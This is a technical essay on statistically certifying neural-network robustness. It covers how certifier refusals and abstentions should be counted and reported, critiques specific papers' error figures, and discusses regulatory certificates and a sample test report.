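Changing ε can mislead users even without sampling error. Li and colleagues give an example with one input, originally 0, where the network fails if the input's absolute value is between 1 and 2. With ε = 2, the input ranges from −2 to 2 and half of all perturbations fail. With ε = 20, only 5% fail, because the same failures make up a smaller share of a wider range. A user with θ = 10% who is refused at ε = 2 could obtain a true certificate at ε = 20 and might wrongly take it as proof of greater robustness.

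Levy and Katz plan to look for other transformations that succeed where Box–Cox fails, which raises a similar problem. Trying each additional transformation makes it more likely that scores that aren't normal will look normal, without adding information about the tail.

With a distribution-free method, the tester can decide before the first draw which attempts are allowed, in which order, and what will count as the result, then divide the error budget so that it covers all the attempts. If a 1% budget is split evenly over five attempts, each gets 0.2%, and a certificate at θ = 1% takes 619 clean draws per attempt instead of 459. If earlier results influenced the choice of a new ε or input, the new check needs fresh draws. If the question hasn't changed, the tester should keep all the old draws and use a confidence sequence, so that failures stay in the record.

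A tester can avoid dividing the budget by choosing the order of the attempts in advance. Suppose the tester plans to check ε = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and to stop for good at the first refusal. The method can issue a false certificate only if it certifies the first ε in the sequence at which p exceeds θ, which happens with probability at most α. The whole sequence therefore has the same error limit as a single check, but one unlucky refusal ends it. A user who starts with a large ε and reduces it until something passes must still divide the budget.

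None of these remedies corrects RoMA's own score, because RoMA has no error budget to divide. Setting the rules in advance at least prevents the user from choosing the most favorable result.

### When an opponent wants a refusal

Some systems certify each input as it arrives and pass the refused ones to a fallback, such as a human operator. An attacker can exploit these refusals. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that someone who tampers with a network's training can later make the certifier abstain at will. This may be enough to disable the system, even if the attacker never causes a wrong answer.

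If an attacker can trigger refusals, the refusal rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how many inputs the fallback must handle. Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day and normally refuses 2% of them, leaving 200 for its operators to review. An attacker who can trigger refusals at will could send them all 10,000. The study therefore recommends designing the fallback for the full load and, where refusals are unavoidable, guaranteeing a limit on how often anyone can force them.

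The fallback also needs its own safety argument, showing how often it fails, how quickly it responds and what happens when it is overloaded. The argument also has to cover where the system operates, since stopping a car whenever its certifier abstains may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a motorway.

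## How should a failure to certify be reported?

A refusal means that a method could not show that a network meets its requirement, even though the network may meet it. Reporting only "not certified" can lead readers to conclude that the network is unsafe, much as people misread a large p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis.

How much we can learn about a network from a refusal depends on how often the method certifies good networks. Suppose half of a regulator's candidate networks have a violation probability p of 0.5%, and the other half have one just above the threshold θ of 1%.

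| Rule | Good networks refused | Bad networks refused | Share of refused networks that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 459 draws, no failures | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| 5,000 draws, up to 33 failures | 5% | 99% | 95% |

A refusal under the 459-draw rule is hardly any evidence against a network, because half of the candidates were bad to begin with, but a refusal under the 5,000-draw rule is strong evidence. A report of a refusal should therefore give the chance that the same test would certify a network well below the threshold.

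### Several outcomes under one word

RoMA reports a refusal as "Fail", which means that the sampled scores failed a normality test. The network may be excellent, but RoMA's only other output is a robustness score, so a reader who doesn't know the algorithm could easily think that the network has failed. Besides the number of failures, Levy and Katz's program could report how badly the sampled scores fitted a normal curve and whether rescaling helped.

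Verification competitions also put different events under one label. Ladner and colleagues list "unknown", timeouts and runtime errors as a single class worth zero points. *Competition Report* (2021), which covers a contest for programs that solve logical formulas, uses "unknown" for programs that gave up, ran out of resources or crashed. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (2024), which compares two tools that check smart contracts, gives zero points for a crash, an indefinite answer or a property that the tool's language can't express. It argues that if inexpressible properties scored worse, a developer could easily avoid the penalty by making the tool accept them and then run forever.

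That is a good reason to give these outcomes the same score in a ranking, but users need to know which one occurred. More time may help after a timeout but probably not after a crash, and if the tool can't express the property, users need a different tool.

The 2026 neural network competition has a separate label for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they count. If the input is allowed but the network's output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers label the result "correct with tolerance". The tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise tools that reported a proof.

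Li and colleagues usually report ProCerDCL's positive verdicts, negative verdicts and refusals separately, which is the clearest practice among these examples. However, one table gives only the number of certified inputs. For an image classifier at the strictest threshold, that number is 12 of 50. The text adds that 24 others received negative verdicts, which leaves 14 refusals. For another classifier, 40 of 50 inputs were certified, but readers can't tell how many of the other ten were refusals.

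Their word "conclusive" also needs explaining. In one experiment, they changed only nine pixels in the corner of a digit image and searched for the largest change they could certify. They call the results conclusive for 199 of 200 inputs because those searches found a certifiable size below the search limit. Yet in 198 of the 200 searches, the final check ended in a refusal. Both figures are correct, but the first counts completed searches and the second counts final checks, so a report should always state what its answer rate counts.

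### Abstentions in accuracy figures

Papers on randomized smoothing usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues keep abstentions in the total, so an abstention lowers the figure as much as a wrong label does, and a method can't improve its score by refusing difficult images.

The remainder is not a failure rate, however. On ImageNet, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, while the same classifier labels 67% of images correctly. So 18 of the missing 51 percentage points come from images with the right label but no certificate at that radius. These figures don't show that an attack within the radius would succeed on those images. The other 33 points combine wrong labels and abstentions, which the paper could have listed separately without more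 computation.

Hiding abstentions does more damage when users rely on the certificate itself. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use smoothing to protect personal data. If every input within a radius gets the same label, someone who sees only the label can't tell which of those inputs produced it. In their test on medical insurance records, the smoothed classifier abstained on up to 8.12% of inputs when it used 1,000 noisy copies of each input, and on up to 3.63% when it used 5,000. Jin and colleagues report these rates next to the radii because an input without a certificate has no radius, and they warn that suppressing abstentions "would overstate the certified guarantee".

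In another experiment, the classifier had to return the majority label every time, so it could not abstain. An attacker was trying to reconstruct faces by submitting images and watching the labels change. If the classifier could have abstained, the attack might have failed simply because it got no answers, and smoothing would have appeared to protect privacy better than it does. Results on how many inputs have a guarantee should include abstentions, but abstentions can distort a measurement of how well a defence works when it does answer.

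### What an average leaves out

Averages raise a similar problem. At a perturbation size ε of 0.04, RoMA gave a score for 90.48% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the ten category averages that Levy and Katz report have a mean of 98.36%. These averages presumably leave out the refused images, although the caption describes them as covering all 10,000.

If so, the true mean could be quite different. Robustness scores lie between 0 and 1, which gives simple limits for the missing ones:

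lowest possible mean = answer rate × mean of the answered queries

highest possible mean = lowest possible mean + (1 − answer rate)

Here the lowest value is 0.9048 × 98.36%, or 89.0%, and the highest is 98.5%, so the average failure probability could be anywhere from 1.5% to 11.0%. This assumes that the refusals were spread evenly over the categories, since the paper doesn't report an answer rate for each category.

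The limits also help to judge comparisons between categories, such as cats (an average failure probability of 2.9%) and trucks (0.6%). Suppose both categories had an answer rate of 90.48%, and the refused cat images had the same average failure probability as the other cat images. For trucks to be as fragile as cats overall, the refused truck images would need an average failure probability of about 25%. That seems unlikely, so the difference is probably real. But birds, dogs and cats differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, so slight differences among the refused images could reverse their order.

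A changing answer rate can also distort a trend. Levy and Katz plot the average robustness of the test images as ε increases, but RoMA refuses more often at small and large values of ε. Each point on the curve may therefore average a different set of images, which could account for part of the decline. One remedy is to average only the images that received a score at every ε.

Levy and Katz could have computed a better figure from the data they already had. They had recorded 10 million scores at each setting, from 1,000 draws for each of 10,000 images. The share of these scores above τ estimates the average failure probability over all 10,000 images, including the refused ones, to within about 0.03 percentage points at 95% confidence.

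When researchers can't determine the missing radii, a median is safer than a mean. Jin and colleagues summarise their certified radii by the median. If that median covers only certified inputs, counting abstentions on 8.12% of inputs as radii of zero would move it from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of the certified radii. The possible shift in a mean depends on how extreme the missing values might be.

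Researchers can also report a result with and without the doubtful cases. Li and colleagues did this when they compared certified perturbation sizes with the sizes an attack needed. For 24 image tasks, where nearly all inputs had a usable certificate, the average correlation was 0.55 with one compiler and 0.56 with the other. Adding three text tasks, where many more inputs lacked a usable certificate, barely changed the averages, which became 0.56 and 0.55.

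The report should also include the computation used on refused queries. In ProCerDCL's searches for the largest certifiable size, most draws went to refusals, so an average over successful checks alone would greatly understate how much computation the method needs. Li and colleagues average over all searches, and *Competition Report* includes the time spent on "unknown" answers in each program's computing time.

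### gRoMA's missing scores and error figures

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) introduced the method of averaging RoMA's scores over images from one category. The algorithm skips images that the network misclassifies, but it has no step for handling a "Fail" from RoMA. The tested network had an accuracy of 93.7%, so the algorithm would typically skip about 6 of every 100 images before any refusals. Certified accuracy would count both the misclassified images and the refusals as errors.

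The experiment used 100 images per category. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane images focused on a single model, the Airbus A320-200, so they don't support a claim about airplanes in general.

The meaning of the scores is also unclear. The paper defines them as the probability that a perturbation changes the category's confidence score by less than 0.07. But RoMA, which supplies the numbers, measures how often a wrong label's score stays below τ. Levy and Katz set τ to 0.6 in their experiments, although the *gRoMA* paper attributes 0.07 to them.

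Each category score comes with a probability that it is wrong by more than five percentage points. The paper puts this probability below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other categories. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent values that must lie between two fixed limits a and b:

P(|average − true mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²)

A robustness score is known to lie between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2 · exp(−0.5), or 1.21. Every probability is at most 1, so the inequality gives no information about the probability of a five-point error. Even the one-sided version shows only that the probability is at most 61%.

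The published figures are much smaller because the paper estimates a and b from the data. It sets them five standard deviations below and above the mean, on the grounds that a normal variable almost never falls outside that range. The figure for ships implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. But a normal distribution with this spread and a mean of 99.52% would put over 40% of the scores above 100%, the highest possible score. The paper cites RoMA's normality test in support, but that test examines perturbed copies of one image, not robustness scores from different images.

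Suppose 5% of the images in a category have a robustness of zero and the rest are perfectly robust, so the true mean is 95%. A random sample of 100 images has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of containing none of the bad ones. If it contains none, all the scores are 100%, their standard deviation is zero, and the method would report a perfect average with no possibility of error. That 0.6% chance of being off by five points is over a thousand times the 0.0005% that the paper gives for several categories.

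With the correct limits, 100 images determine the mean to within about 16 percentage points at 99% confidence. Reaching five points would take 1,060 images per category, slightly more than the 1,000 per category in the CIFAR-10 test set. These figures assume that no image is missing, so refusals would add uncertainty.

### A certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl propose using RoMA and gRoMA to issue certificates that developers could submit under AI law. An authority first sets and publishes the maximum acceptable failure rate, θ, and the perturbations to be covered. A tester then computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if this bound is at most θ. Publishing the threshold before testing lets everyone see how much risk the authority has accepted and prevents the developer from changing the requirement to fit the result.

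Levy and Perl want the outcome to be a pass or a fail, and they write that a second test against the same requirement "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". When the evidence is random, a second test may do neither. For example, a network with p = 0.5% meets the requirement at θ = 1%, but a repeat of the test under the 5,000-draw rule would fail to certify it about 5% of the time. An authority that withdrew certificates after such results would penalize some developers whose networks meet the requirement.

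A re-test needs three possible outcomes. At a 1% risk of error in each direction, up to 33 failures in 5,000 draws would confirm the certificate, and 68 or more would refute it. With 34 to 67 failures, the re-test would be inconclusive, and the authority should ask for more draws.

When the scores fail the normality test, the tester has two options under the proposal. The first is to narrow the set of perturbations until the scores pass, certify that part and flag the rest as uncertified. The second is to check every possible perturbation, which requires no assumption about the scores but is feasible only for small sets, such as the single-character typos in a sentence. For high-risk systems, Levy and Perl suggest that the authority may require either full coverage or a documented statement of what the certificate does not cover.

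Flagging the gaps is clearly better than reporting only "Fail". But narrowing the perturbations can change what is certified. Levy and Perl give the example of replacing typing errors with substitutions of similar words, for which the scores usually pass. The new certificate doesn't cover typing errors, which users will still make.

Flagging a condition as uncertified also doesn't remove its risk from the total. For an emergency braking system, Levy and Perl divide the risk among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They multiply the failure probability under each condition by how often the condition occurs and require the sum to stay below one in a billion. If the tester can't certify the system for scratched lenses, the system's failure probability under that condition could be as high as 1. If 0.1% of driving takes place with a scratched lens, the guaranteed limit on the total is at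 least 0.1%, a million times too high.

Counting failures would improve this. If 1,000 draws produced no failures, the failure probability would be at most 0.46% at 99% confidence. Scratches would then contribute at most 0.00046% to the total, which is still 4,600 times the allowed amount, so the braking system would have to detect a scratched lens and switch to a fallback. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that makes the vehicle perform a safe manoeuvre when conditions leave the certified range, and the flagged conditions would have to trigger it too. They mention distribution-free methods, which include failure counts, only as a subject for future research.

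They also acknowledge that a cautious bound may lead developers to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. A pass-or-fail certificate makes this more likely, because it gives the same result to a system that exceeds the limit and one that the tester couldn't certify.

### One failure in a billion

The braking example requires 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a billion. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. If no draw fails, the inequality requires

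n = ln(1/α)/(2θ²) = 4.605/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

draws, where α is the error budget of 1%. At the speed of Levy and Katz's computer, these would take about 16 million years, compared with 12 days for the 4.6 billion draws that counting requires.

A certificate for all pedestrians, rather than for one photograph, requires independent draws from all the situations in which pedestrians appear. Even the smaller number, 4.6 billion draws, would then require a newly chosen photograph for each draw. Under gRoMA's procedure, the n in Hoeffding's inequality also counts photographs, and each photograph needs its own RoMA run.

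RoMA is supposed to avoid such numbers by fitting a curve, but using it within gRoMA doesn't help here, because Hoeffding's inequality still has to allow for differences between photographs, however precisely RoMA measures each one. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a case study but report no tested network, sample size or measured failure rate, so the study gives no evidence that any system could reach the proposed limit.

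Levy and Perl also use the same number with two different units. The aviation requirement that inspired it is one failure in a billion *per hour of operation*, while RoMA estimates a probability *per perturbed input*. A camera taking 30 images per second produces 108,000 images per hour. If a single misread image counts as a system failure, the limit per image has to be 108,000 times stricter, or about one in 10¹⁴. Certifying that limit by counting would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ draws without a failure, or around 3,500 years at the same speed.

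The right way to convert errors on single images into system failures per hour depends on the system. A braking system that reacts only to several consecutive images could tolerate more single errors, and most images contain no pedestrian in danger. But a scratch on the lens persists from one image to the next, so errors in consecutive images are not independent. A certificate stated per hour needs an explicit argument for how errors on single images lead to system failure.

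### What the law asks for

Levy and Perl write that Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require developers to document that high-risk systems are robust, without specifying what form the evidence must take. They say current AI standards deal almost entirely with process, meaning how developers build and manage a system, and set no measurable result that the system must achieve. If they are right, a developer could follow every step of a documented process whether the robustness test produced a certificate, a negative verdict or a refusal.

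According to Levy and Perl, aviation guidelines assign each function an acceptable failure probability based on how critical it is. A test can be called inconclusive only if there is a numerical limit like this to compare its evidence against. Someone still has to decide what to do after an inconclusive test.

Levy and Perl want the official record to include θ and the reasons for choosing it. It should also contain every certification attempt, including those that ended in a refusal. Otherwise, an authority that receives one successful test can't know how many attempts came before it.

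### A sample report

The report below concerns an imaginary network and photograph. It opens with a plain sentence that rules out both misreadings of a refusal, for readers who will read no further.

The entry for the distribution has to be precise, because small choices can change the result a lot. Li and colleagues found that clipping perturbed pixels back to the valid range made the certified sizes for a digit classifier 1.55 times larger. The background of a digit image is already at the lowest valid value, so clipping cancels half of the changes there. Two reports with the same ε could thus describe very different tests.

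Readers can use the entry on the test's sensitivity to judge how informative the refusal is. The tester planned two attempts and split the 1% error budget equally between them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The test did not show that the network meets the limit of 1%, and it did not show that the network exceeds it. |
| Outcome | Refusal |
| Reason | The interval for the failure probability contains the limit of 1%. |
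| Definition of failure | A wrong label receives a score above 0.6. |
| Draws and failures | 2,000 draws, 14 failures (0.70%); a certificate required 9 or fewer |
| Interval | 0.31% to 1.34%; each limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong |
| Estimate from a fitted curve | None, because the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling |
| Distribution | Independent uniform changes of up to 0.04 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, then clipped to that scale |
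| Execution | Deployed version of the network, one image at a time; random seed and all 14 failing inputs saved |
| Sensitivity of the test | Certifies a network with p = 0.1% over 99.9% of the time, and one with p = 0.5% about 46% of the time |
| Attempts | First of two planned attempts; no earlier tests of this photograph |
| Answer rate | 179 of 200 photographs (89.5%): 171 certificates, 8 negative verdicts, 21 refusals |
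| Next step | Make 10,000 fresh draws and certify if at most 74 fail. If p is 0.7%, this has about a 71% chance of success. Until then, treat the network as uncertified for this photograph, and investigate the 14 failing inputs. |
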